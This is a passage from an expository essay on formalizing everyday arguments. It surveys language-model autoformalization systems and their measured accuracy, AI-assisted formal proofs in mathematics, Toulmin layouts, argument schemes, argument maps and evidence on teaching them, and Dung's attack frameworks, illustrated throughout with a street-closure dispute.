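| Assuming the whole is like its parts | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

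One claim in the aircraft spacing case, for example, was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. It had four premises, but three stated only that parts of the training had a specification. The argument in the single airspace case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, but it didn't cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

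These numbers are rough. Fifteen of the 16 cases of using the wrong reasons involve a single inference that the document repeats. Greenwell and colleagues also chose these three safety cases from eight partly because non-experts could follow them, and two of the three were preliminary. The reviewers often disagreed. In the aircraft spacing case, each reviewer found two examples of ambiguous or misleading language, but not the same two.

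Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds of flaw is strictly formal, so a prover would not necessarily catch any of them. A prover can reject a conclusion that does not follow, but an engineer can always add a premise that makes it follow, such as "if someone has reviewed the code and it has passed its tests, it will meet its deadlines". In his example of equivocation, a program takes the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and derives that Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river.

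Wehr would answer that the added premise is the benefit of formalizing. An engineer who formalizes the airspace argument has to write "if every region is safe, the whole airspace is safe", and a reader may well then think of the handovers. Graydon accepts that formalization could turn hidden errors into false premises, but a person still has to notice that they are false. None of these studies measured whether people notice more errors this way than when reading ordinary prose.

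Graydon examined twenty papers that proposed making safety, security or similar arguments more formal, and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. In one computer security project, the researchers reported that writing a formal argument before the informal one revealed which assumptions were critical, but some of their industrial partners saw no use for the formal argument and wanted to skip it. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) still cited fallacies as a reason to put safety cases into a machine-checked logic, though they granted that these are mainly for people to read.

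Graydon proposes an experiment in which one group of volunteers would review an argument for informal flaws only, and another for both formal and informal flaws. Researchers could measure how much time a prover would save and how many formal flaws people miss without one. He would also test how well managers and engineers understand the same argument in symbols and in words. He warns that formalization could make a system less safe if the symbols cause readers to make more safety errors than the prover finds.

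## Translation by language models and its measured accuracy

The resident who kept revising her formulas until the prover found a proof wrote each of them herself. A language model can now write them for her. Researchers call this autoformalization: a program takes text in ordinary language and produces formulas for a theorem prover. Most current systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims and marks which one is the conclusion.
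2. The model chooses names and predicates.
3. It writes a formula for each claim.
4. Some systems add background knowledge that the text takes for granted.
5. A theorem prover tests whether the conclusion follows.
6. If the prover cannot read the formulas, the system returns the error message to the model, which tries again.

Choosing predicates is harder than it looks. In a survey from October 2026, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give three formulas for "Every student passed some exam":

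- ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y(Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x,y)))
- ∀x(Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
- ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y∃g(Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x,y,g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

Any of these formulas will do if the sentence stands alone. But if another premise is about which exam somebody passed, PassedSomeExam is useless, and if another is about grades, only the formula with Grade can connect to it. So choosing the best formula requires knowing the rest of the argument.

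Brunello and colleagues therefore define the full task as producing a formula, a list of its symbols, the intended meaning of each symbol in English, and any background axioms. Wehr asks an author for something close to this with his guide and labelled axioms. Virtually all the methods in the survey aim to produce only the formula, so the reader has to guess what a predicate means from a name like "Passed".

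### A tall man who loved cheese

Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, built a system called NL2FOL to detect fallacies. In their main example, someone meets a tall man who loves eating cheese and concludes that all tall people like cheese. NL2FOL handles it as follows:

1. A language model separates the claim, "A tall man loved to eat cheese", from what the speaker infers, "All tall people like cheese".
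2. The model lists the things mentioned, which are the man, the cheese and people. The system also works out that the man is one of the people, which suggests the quantifier "there is" for him.
3. The model lists the properties: Tall, Love and Like.
4. The system compares the properties in pairs and asks whether one implies the other. It concludes that whoever loves cheese likes it, and that whoever likes cheese loves it.
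5. The model combines everything into one formula. With T(x) for "x is tall", L(x) for "x loves cheese" and K(x) for "x likes cheese", it amounts to:

(∃x(T(x) ∧ L(x)) ∧ ∀x(L(x) → K(x)) ∧ ∀x(K(x) → L(x))) → ∀y(T(y) → K(y))

6. A solver, which is a kind of theorem prover, looks for an interpretation that makes this formula false. It finds one, so NL2FOL reports a fallacy.
7. A language model puts the counterexample into English: John is tall and likes cheese, while Jane is tall and nothing requires her to like it.

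The system adds unstated premises when it compares properties. It adds that whoever loves cheese likes it, which is sensible because the speaker moved from "loved" to "like" without comment. It also adds that whoever likes cheese loves it, which is false. This second premise doesn't change the result here, since the argument is invalid with or without it, but it would make "Ann likes cheese, so she loves it" valid.

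In NL2FOL's example of a valid argument, a boy is jumping on a skateboard in the middle of a red bridge, so he is doing a skateboarding trick. The conclusion does not follow from the stated premise, so NL2FOL uses a language model to add the premise that anyone who jumps on the skateboard does a trick. This is little more than the associated conditional in general form, and it is doubtful, since a beginner can jump on a skateboard without doing a trick. The solver then only has to apply modus ponens, so whether the argument counts as valid depends on the premise the language model supplies.

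### Fallacies from quizzes and climate news

Lalwani and colleagues tested NL2FOL on two collections of fallacies. LOGIC has 2,449 examples, mostly from quiz websites, and LOGICCLIMATE has 1,079 from news articles about climate change. The valid arguments came from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which annotators marked whether one sentence follows from the other. Each test used equal numbers of fallacies and valid arguments, so their published scores also give the number of mistakes of each kind per hundred cases:

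| Method | Quiz fallacies caught | Valid arguments wrongly flagged | Climate fallacies caught | Valid arguments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 96 | 4 | 42 | 2 |
| NL2FOL | 82 | 26 | 80 | 20 |
| NL2FOL without background knowledge | 88 | 81 | 94 | 80 |

Without background knowledge, NL2FOL rejects about four out of five valid arguments, because people rarely state every premise an argument needs. Adding that knowledge helps a great deal, but most of the remaining errors come from this step. Experts who reviewed 100 errors attributed 54 to missing or wrong background knowledge and only 13 to writing the final formula. One argument was that two dogs fighting in a field are outside, but the system did not supply the premise that fields are outdoors. Another was that a woman sitting on a park bench is in a park. This inference requires combining two facts, that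 she is sitting on something and that it is a park bench, but NL2FOL checks only whether a single property implies another.

GPT-4o did much better than NL2FOL on the quiz fallacies, perhaps because its training data included the quizzes and their answers, as Lalwani and colleagues suggest. On climate news, GPT-4o flagged few arguments and missed more than half of the fallacies. NL2FOL caught nearly twice as many fallacies but raised ten times as many false alarms. That trade-off would be a bad one for an editor whose contributors mostly reason well. If ten arguments in a hundred were fallacious, NL2FOL would catch eight of them and wrongly flag 18 others.

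Even these numbers probably overstate the accuracy of both methods. All the valid arguments describe simple scenes, such as a baseball player by a fence, and none is about the climate. A program could get a high score by recognizing the subject alone, so the test does not show that NL2FOL can distinguish good arguments about climate policy from bad ones. NL2FOL also counts every invalid argument as a fallacy, which would include the reasonable prediction that it will snow in Calgary this winter. It can also miss a fallacy by translating it into a valid argument. Given the sentence "Everyone is doing the Low-Carb Diet" with no supporting reason, it used the same formula as premise and conclusion, and the solver accepted it.

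When GPT-4o judged the finished formulas instead of the solver, accuracy fell from 78% to 69% on the quiz fallacies and from 80% to 73% on the climate ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would presumably supply better premises, but the solver would still not check whether they were true.

### A slot for common knowledge

*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) gives the language model more freedom. The system checks whether the conclusion of a piece of reasoning follows from what comes before it. The model writes a short program with separate sections for the claims in the text, definitions of how the predicates behave, and common knowledge, meaning any unstated assumption the model treats as necessary. A reader can therefore see which premises came from the text and which the model added.

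FoVer runs several checks before it tests the conclusion. If the claims contradict each other, it stops and reports a paradox. If the definitions conflict with the claims, it drops those definitions. If the common knowledge conflicts with the rest, it stops. It also stops if the model has listed the conclusion as common knowledge, though this never happened in the experiments. That check would not catch the associated conditional, which begs the question just as badly but is a different formula from the conclusion.

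Pei and colleagues used two leading models of 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three kinds of material. ProofWriter consists of computer-generated facts and rules. FOLIO consists of short stories whose premises and conclusions experts wrote in both English and logic. REVEAL contains step-by-step answers that language models gave to ordinary questions, with human judgments about whether the logic holds. They took REVEAL's questions from two sources, StrategyQA and MuSiQue. In each cell of the table, the result for GPT-4o comes first:

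| Material | Model alone | FoVer without common knowledge | FoVer with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (200 problems) | 43.5%, 54.5% | 95.5%, 94.0% | 89.5%, 91.0% |
| FOLIO (203) | 72.4%, 75.4% | 70.4%, 71.9% | 70.9%, 75.9% |
| REVEAL, StrategyQA (120) | 79.2%, 75.8% | 50.8%, 53.3% | 59.2%, 68.3% |
| REVEAL, MuSiQue (120) | 55.0%, 64.2% | 70.0%, 71.7% | 74.2%, 78.3% |

FoVer's advantage is very large on the artificial rules but disappears on FOLIO. Adding common knowledge lowers accuracy on ProofWriter, because its rules are often contrary to fact and true background knowledge contradicts them, but it helps everywhere else. Even FOLIO sometimes needs common knowledge, although its problems are supposed to be complete. In one problem, the formulas include the premise that Lily is a customer, which the English text never mentions.

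The model did better on StrategyQA without translation. More than a quarter of GPT-4o's translations of that dataset failed to run, which Pei and colleagues attribute to the vagueness of the questions. One phrase, "longer than every number discovered in Pi", would also be hard for a person to put into a formula. Translation helped on MuSiQue, where the questions are about definite facts. Arguments about policy are more like the vague questions in StrategyQA.

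### Checking one step at a time

A single bad formula can ruin the translation of a whole problem. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, get around this by translating one step at a time. A language model first writes out its reasoning in English, citing the premises or earlier steps that support each step, and then labels the conclusion true, false or uncertain. The system translates each step, uses the theorem prover to check whether it follows from the support it cites, and discards the steps that fail.

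If the model answered "true" or "false", the system keeps that answer regardless of the prover's results. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover tries to derive the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises and the steps that passed. If either attempt succeeds, the system changes the answer.

Five language models took part, most of them fast, cheap ones well behind the best of late 2026. Their average accuracy was:

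| Problems | Model reasons in words | Prover gets the whole problem | Prover checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (182) | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA (210) | 65.0% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| ProofWriter (225) | 87.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| PrOntoQA (200) | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last three sets are artificial, and the prover does well on two of them even when the model translates the whole problem at once. On FOLIO, whose sentences are more natural, translating everything at once did worse than letting the model reason in words, and checking steps worked best.

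The improvement came from the prover finishing deductions that the models had left incomplete. Before the prover ran, the models labeled about 27% of the true conclusions and 31% of the false ones "uncertain", but they very rarely labeled a true conclusion false or a false one true. About 93% of their steps passed the check. The prover changed 378 answers, and 326 of the changes were correct.

Of the 52 wrong changes, 41 happened because the formulas contradicted each other, which let the prover derive anything. One cause was translating an exclusive "either … or" as the logical "or" that allows both. In the "if" part of a conditional, this makes the rule cover cases its author meant to exclude, which can lead to contradictions with other premises. A consistency check like FoVer's would probably have caught many of these errors.

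Canoğlu and Qara also let the prover overrule definite answers, which did slightly more harm than good, though it overturned only 13 of 2,500. This fits poorly with Wehr's view of logic as a regulator, because he wants it to expose confident mistakes. The step checks were still useful as a warning. On ProofWriter, the models' own answers were right 91% of the time when every step passed and 66% when only some did. The prover rejected fewer than 3% of simple modus ponens steps, but more than a fifth of those that combined several inferences or merely reworded something, which are also the steps a careful human reader would check most closely.

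### The right answer from the wrong formula

All these percentages measure whether a system reached the right verdict. Researchers rely on verdicts because expert-written formulas are expensive, but a formula can misstate a sentence and still lead to the right one. Suppose a model translates the resident's general premise with a two-way conditional:

∀x(S(x) ↔ C(x))

The formula is well formed, and C(m) still follows from it and S(m), so the prover reports a valid argument and the system gets a full score. But the formula attributes to the resident a claim she never made, that the city should close no street except those that run past schools. Errors can also cancel out. If a model writes Shorter(x,y) for "y is shorter than x" in every premise and in the conclusion, each formula means the opposite of its sentence, but the verdict does not change.

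The alternative is to compare the model's formula with an expert's. Some measures count the differences between the symbols in the two formulas, so they lower the score for harmless choices such as a different name for a predicate. Another measure, the LE score, ignores the quantifiers and calculates how often the two formulas agree in a truth table. If S means "runs past a school" and C means "the city should close it", then "the city should close every street that runs past a school" becomes S → C, and its reversal, "every street the city should close runs past a school", becomes C → S. These agree in two of the four rows, so the reversal scores 50%. A formula that is correct except for having ∃ in place of ∀ scores 100%. The original version of the LE score also pairs the predicates of the two formulas in whatever way gives the highest score, so it could pair S with C and give the reversal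 100% as well.

Brunello and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which the researcher gives the model the predicates with their meanings and accepts only formulas that are logically equivalent to the expert's. They report that the leading reasoning models do well on this test when asked only to think step by step, but they don't rank the models. Some studies report excellent translation and others poor because they set different tasks under the same name. The benchmarks also contain mistakes. A 2026 review of FOLIO and of MALLS, another popular collection, found so many wrong or ambiguous formulas that they could substantially distort the scores, and the reviewers released corrected versions.

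The strict test is a fair way to compare models, but it gives them written definitions of words like "close", and deciding what such words mean is what matters most in everyday argument. Brunello and colleagues found no work that directly evaluates how well a model chooses the symbols and explains them.

### Errors that leave a formula well formed

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, asked people to compare formal statements with the English they came from, and gave them a list of errors to look for. The list applies to any logic, though their own translations were into Lean and Isabelle, another proof language with a richer logic. Here are its main entries with examples from Mill Street, where the right-hand column puts the faulty formula back into English:

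| Error | Original sentence | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | Church Lane is shorter than Mill Street. | Mill Street is shorter than Church Lane. |
| Reversed conditional | If a street runs past a school, the city should close it. | If the city should close a street, it runs past a school. |
| Misplaced quantifier | Every resident hates the traffic on some street. | There is some street whose traffic every resident hates. |
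| Misplaced negation | Not every street is safe. | No street is safe. |
| Changed connective | Every pupil walks or cycles. | Every pupil walks and cycles. |
| Changed number | At least five councillors are in favour. | More than five councillors are in favour. |
| Lost modality | Ambulances may need Mill Street. | Ambulances need Mill Street. |
| Changed predicate | The city should close Mill Street. | The city will close Mill Street. |
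| Added fact | Mill Street runs past a school. | Mill Street runs past a school, and children cross it. |

The annotators also looked for claims the translation had left out and symbols that did not come from the source. Xu and colleagues do not say how common each error is.

A theorem prover accepts every sentence in the right-hand column. Some of the errors will show up indirectly. Reversing the conditional, for example, makes the Mill Street argument invalid, and the counterexample may lead someone to recheck the premise. Lost modality is more dangerous because it usually makes a premise stronger. If a neighbour says that ambulances may need the street, that is a reason to find out whether they do, but the formula says that they do, which is a reason to keep the street open. A stronger premise is more likely to make an argument valid, so the prover will not report a problem.

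In the last row, Xu and colleagues count it as an error to add a bridging fact that the source does not give, but NL2FOL and FoVer add such facts on purpose to complete an argument. Adding them makes sense for finding out whether an argument can work, while counting them as errors makes sense for recording what its author said. FoVer's separate slot for added facts lets a reader who checks it do both.

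The clearest evidence of how often these errors survive comes from tests on e-SNLI, a set of everyday sentence pairs with written explanations of how the two sentences are related. The system of Xu and colleagues drafts a translation, checks it with a prover and several language-model judges, and revises it up to five times. The prover accepted 99.7% of the final translations of 100 problems, but only 63.3% were both accepted by the prover and judged faithful to the English by a separate language model. That model is an unreliable judge, since it agreed with human annotators in only about 70% of the cases they checked. People also examined the final translations of 25 of the problems and found 13 correct. This sample deliberately included many problems on which judges had disagreed, so it was probably harder than average.

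Automatic repair can introduce errors of meaning, because the system sometimes passes the prover's checks by changing what the author said. In one e-SNLI problem, the system closed a gap in the reasoning by adding the premise that a certain individual was human. The text had never stated this, and the judges did not notice. Xu and colleagues traced newly unfaithful statements to the revisions that had caused them. About half came from attempts to fix type errors (such as applying a predicate to the wrong sort of thing), and the rest from attempts to fix the inference or the syntax.

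### How much of the test material is real argument?

The survey lists seven collections of English sentences paired with formulas, about 175,000 pairs in total. A program generated 100,000 of them from templates. People wrote both the English and the formulas in only two collections, which together have about 4,000 pairs. One is FOLIO, and the other contains students' answers to exercises in a logic textbook.

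The tests of reasoning are no closer to public debate. All 817 problems that Canoğlu and Qara used, including the 182 from FOLIO, are exercises with a known answer. REVEAL contains real reasoning, but language models produced it while answering factual questions. The fallacies in LOGIC come mostly from quizzes, where someone wrote or picked them to be recognizable. LOGICCLIMATE is the only material in these experiments that people published to persuade others, and every example in it is a fallacy.

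A result like 97% on the ProofWriter benchmark shows that models can translate short sentences that are meant literally. Nobody has measured how well models formalize a page of a planning objection or a judge's opinion. Brunello and colleagues note that hardly any systems yet reliably formalize whole collections of ordinary documents, although people often mention law as an application.

### Mathematics, where the labour has collapsed

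In mathematics the change has been dramatic. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a person about a working week. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses this figure to estimate what AI has saved. OpenAI had published a 166-page proof that settled a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a version in Lean at the same time. If a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook, formalizing the paper by hand would have taken:

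166 pages × 40 hours × 20 = 132,800 hours

OpenAI's system needed 17 hours, a reduction by a factor of nearly 8,000. This figure compares working hours with elapsed hours and leaves out the cost of the computers. It also relies on Cook's assumed factor of 20, though with a factor of 2 the time would still fall by a factor of several hundred.

The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Anthropic's AI, Claude, illustrates the same point without any assumptions about pages. Someone who typed a thousand lines every day would need more than 46 years to type it. AI also saves work on small jobs, and Cook now has it write formal proofs to check the calculations in blog posts, which would never have been worth a week's pay.

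One of those checks is a good example of accurate translation. Cook asked Claude to prove some formulas about rotations from an old post, without mentioning that a reader had found a typo in it. Claude noticed that the formula in the post didn't match the accompanying code, correctly concluded that the code was right, and proved that version. It could tell what the author must have meant because only one version was true, a test that is rarely available for an argument about what a city should do.

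Even in mathematics, getting the meaning right still takes human work. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) translated almost an entire logic textbook into more than 85,000 lines of Lean. AI models from early 2026 did most of the writing, but experts still spent about six person-months dealing with more than 600 problems and rewriting roughly 30% of the main definitions, implicit assumptions and central theorems.

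Most of the failures that needed an expert were translation errors. The models missed assumptions that the textbook had introduced many pages earlier, and sometimes wrote statements so loose that they were trivially provable. In one case, a model left two conditions out of a rule for "for all", one of which came at the end of a long definition. Lean accepted the faulty rule, although it allowed invalid inferences. A model then repeatedly tried to prove a theorem that depended on the rule, but could not tell whether the proof was difficult or the rule was wrong. A person had to trace the problem back to the textbook. When Feng and colleagues turned the finished work into a test, the best of 17 models scored 20.3% on the formalization tasks. The test is strict because a formalization must match the experts' version very closely, and newer models would probably do better.

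### Tedium and meaning

Wehr blamed the lack of interest in his format on the difficulty of writing the proofs and of reading them. AI removes most of the first difficulty. A model can draft the formulas, the guide and the English version of each axiom, and can repair the syntax when the prover reports an error. It could also help a neighbour read a proof by answering questions about it. The neighbour would then depend on the model's English rather than the formulas, a risk that Wehr already saw in the translations authors write themselves.

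AI helps less with getting people to agree on what the words mean. Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis states long before anyone wrote it in Lean, so the experts who vetted the formal version could compare it with an agreed meaning. The people arguing about Mill Street have no such agreement. If a language model translates the resident's letter, it has to determine which kind of closure she meant. A good model might ask her, but a system built only to produce a valid formula wouldn't need to, because the proof works with any kind of closure.

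She could also ask for a separate version of the argument for each meaning, which would have been too much work when she had to write them herself. The guide for one version would define a closed street as one without private cars between eight and nine on school mornings, and the guide for the other would define it as one without any vehicles at any time. The prover would find both versions valid, and her neighbours could say which general premise they reject.

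## Argument maps and other partly formal methods

An author can also leave every claim in ordinary English and formalize only how the claims support or oppose each other. The author then doesn't have to find a formula for "most" or "should", and people who don't know formal logic can read the result. But a program can no longer check whether a conclusion follows from what the premises mean.

### Toulmin's layout

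In *The Uses of Argument*, Stephen Toulmin complained that the word "premise" covers statements that do quite different jobs. He divided an argument into six parts:

| Part | Its job | Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the speaker wants others to accept | The city should close Mill Street to cars. |
| Data | The facts behind the claim | Mill Street runs past a school. |
| Warrant | The rule that permits the step from data to claim | The city should close streets that run past schools. |
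| Backing | Support for the warrant | Fewer children get hurt where cities have closed such streets. |
| Qualifier | The strength of the step | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the warrant fails | Unless ambulances need the street |

The warrant resembles the general premise of the formal version, but Toulmin treated it as a licence to draw a conclusion. That makes it more like a rule of inference, which Achilles needed and could not get by adding premises. With "presumably" and "unless" attached, it works much like a default rule, so the resident doesn't have to defend a claim about every street that runs past a school. If ambulances turn out to need Mill Street, she can keep the warrant and add an exception.

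Toulmin also thought that the right kind of backing depends on the subject. A lawyer backs a warrant with a statute, and a doctor backs one with clinical results. His layout has a place for either kind of backing, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether the backing is good enough or to determine how much doubt "presumably" allows.

### Schemes and critical questions

Douglas Walton collected templates for common kinds of everyday argument, which he called argument schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions, like those he proposed for expert opinion. Walton and Gordon (2015), in *Formalizing Informal Logic*, give a scheme for practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. For Mill Street it could be filled in like this:

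- Circumstances: Cars use Mill Street while children are arriving at school.
- Action: Closing the street would keep the cars away from the children.
- Goal: The children would then get to school safely.
- Value: Safe journeys protect the children's health.
- So the city should close Mill Street.

The scheme has seven critical questions. Three are about whether the value is legitimate, the goal worthy and the action possible. Another three are about whether a different action would be more effective at changing the circumstances, achieving the goal or promoting the value. The last is whether the action has side effects that damage this value or another one. A neighbour who suggests a crossing guard is raising the possibility of a better action, and one who mentions ambulances is raising a side effect.

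The argument is invalid, since all four premises could be true even if a crossing guard would do the job better. To make it valid, the resident would have to add that no other action is more effective, which she can hardly prove. The scheme leaves this as an open question until somebody has a rival plan. Its critical questions also seem to give her more guidance than a counterexample interpretation, which would show her only that there could be a street like this one that the city should leave open.

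### The case for semiformality

Tim van Gelder, whose group at the University of Melbourne developed software for diagramming arguments, defends such methods as "semiformal". Formality is a matter of degree. Chess and algebra are formal because they have a fixed stock of symbols, exact meanings and strict rules, while politics and conversation have little of this. Van Gelder conjectures that everyday reasoning works best somewhere in between.

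He thinks full formality does not help people who are struggling with an ordinary argument. For innumerable everyday problems, he writes, formal techniques are so impractical that recommending them is "a kind of sophistical sadism". He makes an exception for statistics, which improves people's conclusions about causes and correlations. He also points out that artificial intelligence researchers failed to build formal systems that could make the mundane inferences behind a conversation.

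Van Gelder wrote this around 2007. Part of his case has since weakened because a language model can now draft the formulas, though somebody still has to understand them. He separately claims, without citing any studies, that formulas don't help people to reason.

His own proposal is the argument map. A simple one for Mill Street might look like this:

- The city should close Mill Street to cars.
  - *Because* Mill Street runs past a school, *and* the city should close streets that run past schools.
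  - *Because* Mill Street is too narrow for cars and pedestrians to share.
  - *However,* ambulances need Mill Street to reach the hospital.
    - *However,* the hospital has opened an entrance on another road.

The two claims about schools share a line because neither supports the conclusion without the other, and logicians call such claims linked. The narrowness of the street is a separate reason, so it would still count if the school moved away. Twardy (2003) reports in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* that students often confused the two arrangements and that the maps showed exactly where.

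Van Gelder asks mapmakers to write each claim as a full sentence, remove everything that plays no part in the reasoning, and add unstated assumptions. He also asks them to put more abstract claims nearer the top, though he doubts that anyone could turn this advice into a rule for a machine. His software limits which kinds of box a user can connect, but it can't interpret the text inside them. A user could therefore add an irrelevant reason, such as "Because Mill Street has ten letters in its name", as easily as the claim about schools.

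Language models can now draw argument maps too. The system in *Graphionale* (2026) instructs a model to find the claims in a text, rewrite them concisely, mark the main conclusion and connect each premise to whatever it supports. Adding implied premises is optional. The instructions allow only support arrows, so the map could not include the objection about ambulances. Rewriting the claims also risks changing their meaning, since a model that shortens "ambulances may need Mill Street" could easily drop the "may".

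### Do maps improve reasoning?

Most studies test students before and after a course. To compare results from different tests, researchers divide the average gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The result is called an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, van Gelder (2015) pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses that used mapping and found an average effect of about 0.7. The average was 0.85 for the fifteen courses that made mapping their central activity, with plenty of homework and skilled teachers. For comparison, he cites 0.11 for a semester at university without special training and 0.34 for critical thinking courses generally.

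Those comparisons favour mapping, but they come from different studies with different students. None of the 26 results relied on a control group, which can make a course look better than it is. This problem is probably modest. For critical thinking courses in general, Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) lists an average effect of 0.39 in single-group studies and 0.30 in true experiments. Both figures come from a 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, whose overall estimate, from 341 results with some kind of comparison group, was also 0.30.

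The choice of test may matter more. Many mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) point out that the test's two versions differ in difficulty and share some questions, and that its questions do not measure any one skill consistently. They cite studies in which students took both this test and the logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The effect of mapping was only a third as large on the LSAT. If the same were true of van Gelder's 26 studies, mapping would look no better than an ordinary critical thinking course, though the results for ordinary courses might shrink too.

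Cullen and colleagues used the LSAT to study a 12-week seminar at Princeton. First-year students worked in groups of two or three to map passages from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. They also spent more than five hours a week on mapping exercises and received detailed comments. The 105 seminar students improved by an average of 2.6 questions, while 56 other first-year students improved by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 in effect size. The seminar students started slightly behind, and adjusting for this reduced their advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar also gave the seminar students' essays higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding.

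This is better evidence than a single group's gains, but the university's enrolment rules prevented Cullen and colleagues from assigning students at random. Most control students had wanted to take the seminar but found it full. The control group got no special training in analysing arguments, so the study cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from that of hard texts, weekly practice and close attention from teachers.

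Van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run a large randomized trial comparing argument mapping with a more traditional course. Chang, Lin and Hwang still found little robust evidence in their 2025 review, *Charting the field*. Of the 45 studies they reviewed, 34 were quasi-experiments, which usually compare groups without random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants.

There is even less evidence on whether a diagram is better than text for someone who has an argument to analyse now. In *text vs graphs in argument analysis*, twenty people analysed political debates with both a text editor and a graph editor, and the study found advantages to each. In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026), students say that seeing their claims laid out made connections easier to find and revise. This is encouraging, but it could be true even if their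 arguments got no better.

A demanding course built around argument maps probably improves students' reasoning, but it is still unknown how much of the improvement comes from the maps. Van Gelder himself says that students need good feedback and that too few teachers can give it.

### Does teaching formal logic help?

The best-known story against formal logic courses concerns the textbook author Howard Kahane. A student in the 1960s supposedly asked him how formal logic would help in deciding whether to go to the Vietnam War, and Kahane had no answer. Hatcher (1999) offers an answer in *Why Formal Logic is Essential for Critical Thinking*. The student could list the alternatives, show that one of them has an unacceptable consequence, and eliminate it, using a simple valid pattern at each step. Hatcher published this defence in *Informal Logic*, the journal of the movement that had turned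 away from such courses.

He also rejects the argument that logic is useless because people don't reason that way. Nine out of ten golfers have a poor swing, he says, but it doesn't follow that they ought to swing like that. He thinks students find validity easier to understand than informal standards such as "relevant" and "sufficient". Logic also helps them find missing premises. Someone who says that homosexuality is immoral because it is unnatural commits no obvious fallacy on the usual lists. But the argument needs the premise that whatever is unnatural is wrong, which would also make it wrong to play the viola.

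Hatcher's own data are awkward for a simple defence of logic. They come from the Ennis-Weir test, in which students write an essay criticizing an argument and can score from −9 to 29:

| Course | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formal logic, one semester | 44 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Standard critical thinking, one semester | 23 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Logic applied to real arguments, with writing, two semesters | 977 | 7.5 | 12.8 |

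Students did slightly worse after a standard logic course. Hatcher suspects that such courses spend too much time on truth tables and proofs. Students at his own university, Baker in Kansas, learned a little logic and used it to rewrite real arguments, find missing premises and write arguments of their own. They improved by about one standard deviation, and those he tested again as seniors had kept the gain.

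The comparison does not isolate the effect of logic. The Baker course lasted twice as long and taught writing, which must help on an essay test. Its students also started with lower scores, so they had more room to improve. The comparison groups were small and came from other institutions. A writing course with the same exercises but no logic might have done equally well.

None of these studies compared mapping with formal logic directly, and comparing their gains would reveal little because the tests and course lengths differ. In successful courses of both kinds, though, students took real arguments apart, supplied missing premises and wrote about the results. Hatcher would leave out proofs, which Wehr's format depends on, so his results provide little evidence about whether writing machine-checked proofs would improve reasoning.

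### Arguments that attack each other

A map shows that one claim opposes another, but the reader has to decide which claims to accept. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to calculate which arguments to accept, using only the attacks between them. His framework consists of a collection of arguments and a list of which attacks which, and leaves out what the arguments are about.

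Take three arguments from the dispute about Mill Street:

- A: The hospital has opened an entrance on another road, so ambulances no longer need Mill Street.
- B: Ambulances need Mill Street, so the city should keep it open.
- C: Mill Street runs past a school, so the city should close it.

A attacks B, and B attacks C. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Nothing attacks A, so accept it.
2. A attacks B, so reject B.
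3. The only argument that attacks C is B, which is out, so accept C.

A and C don't refer to each other, but A defends C by defeating its attacker. Dung defines this kind of defense precisely. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. The set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

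Here the admissible sets are the empty set, {A} and {A, C}. The set {C} is not admissible, because B attacks C and C does not attack B. The empty set defends A, because nothing attacks A, and {A} defends C, so neither set contains every argument it defends. Only {A, C} does, so A and C are the arguments to accept.

Now suppose the ambulance service reports that the new entrance won't open until next year. This argument, D, attacks A, and nothing attacks D. The same procedure accepts D, rejects A, accepts B and rejects C. Adding D has reversed the verdict on Mill Street although nobody withdrew anything, so the method is not monotonic. If B and C attacked each other and there were no other arguments, the procedure could not start. {B} and {C} would both be admissible, a standoff like the one that default rules produced.

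Computing which arguments to accept is easy because people have already done the difficult part, which is deciding whether A really defeats B. The program represents the arguments only as letters, so it can't check that decision, and it accepts any argument that nobody attacks, however bad. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's work suggests a partial remedy. They formalize the arguments as well and use a prover to check that an objection conflicts with its target, but this requires the formulas that a partly formal method was supposed to avoid.

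### Weights and proof standards

Dung's basic framework also treats all attacks as equally strong. In Gordon and Walton's program Carneades, an audience marks the statements it accepts and gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. Each disputed statement then has to meet its own proof standard, much as a criminal charge requires stronger proof than a claim for damages.

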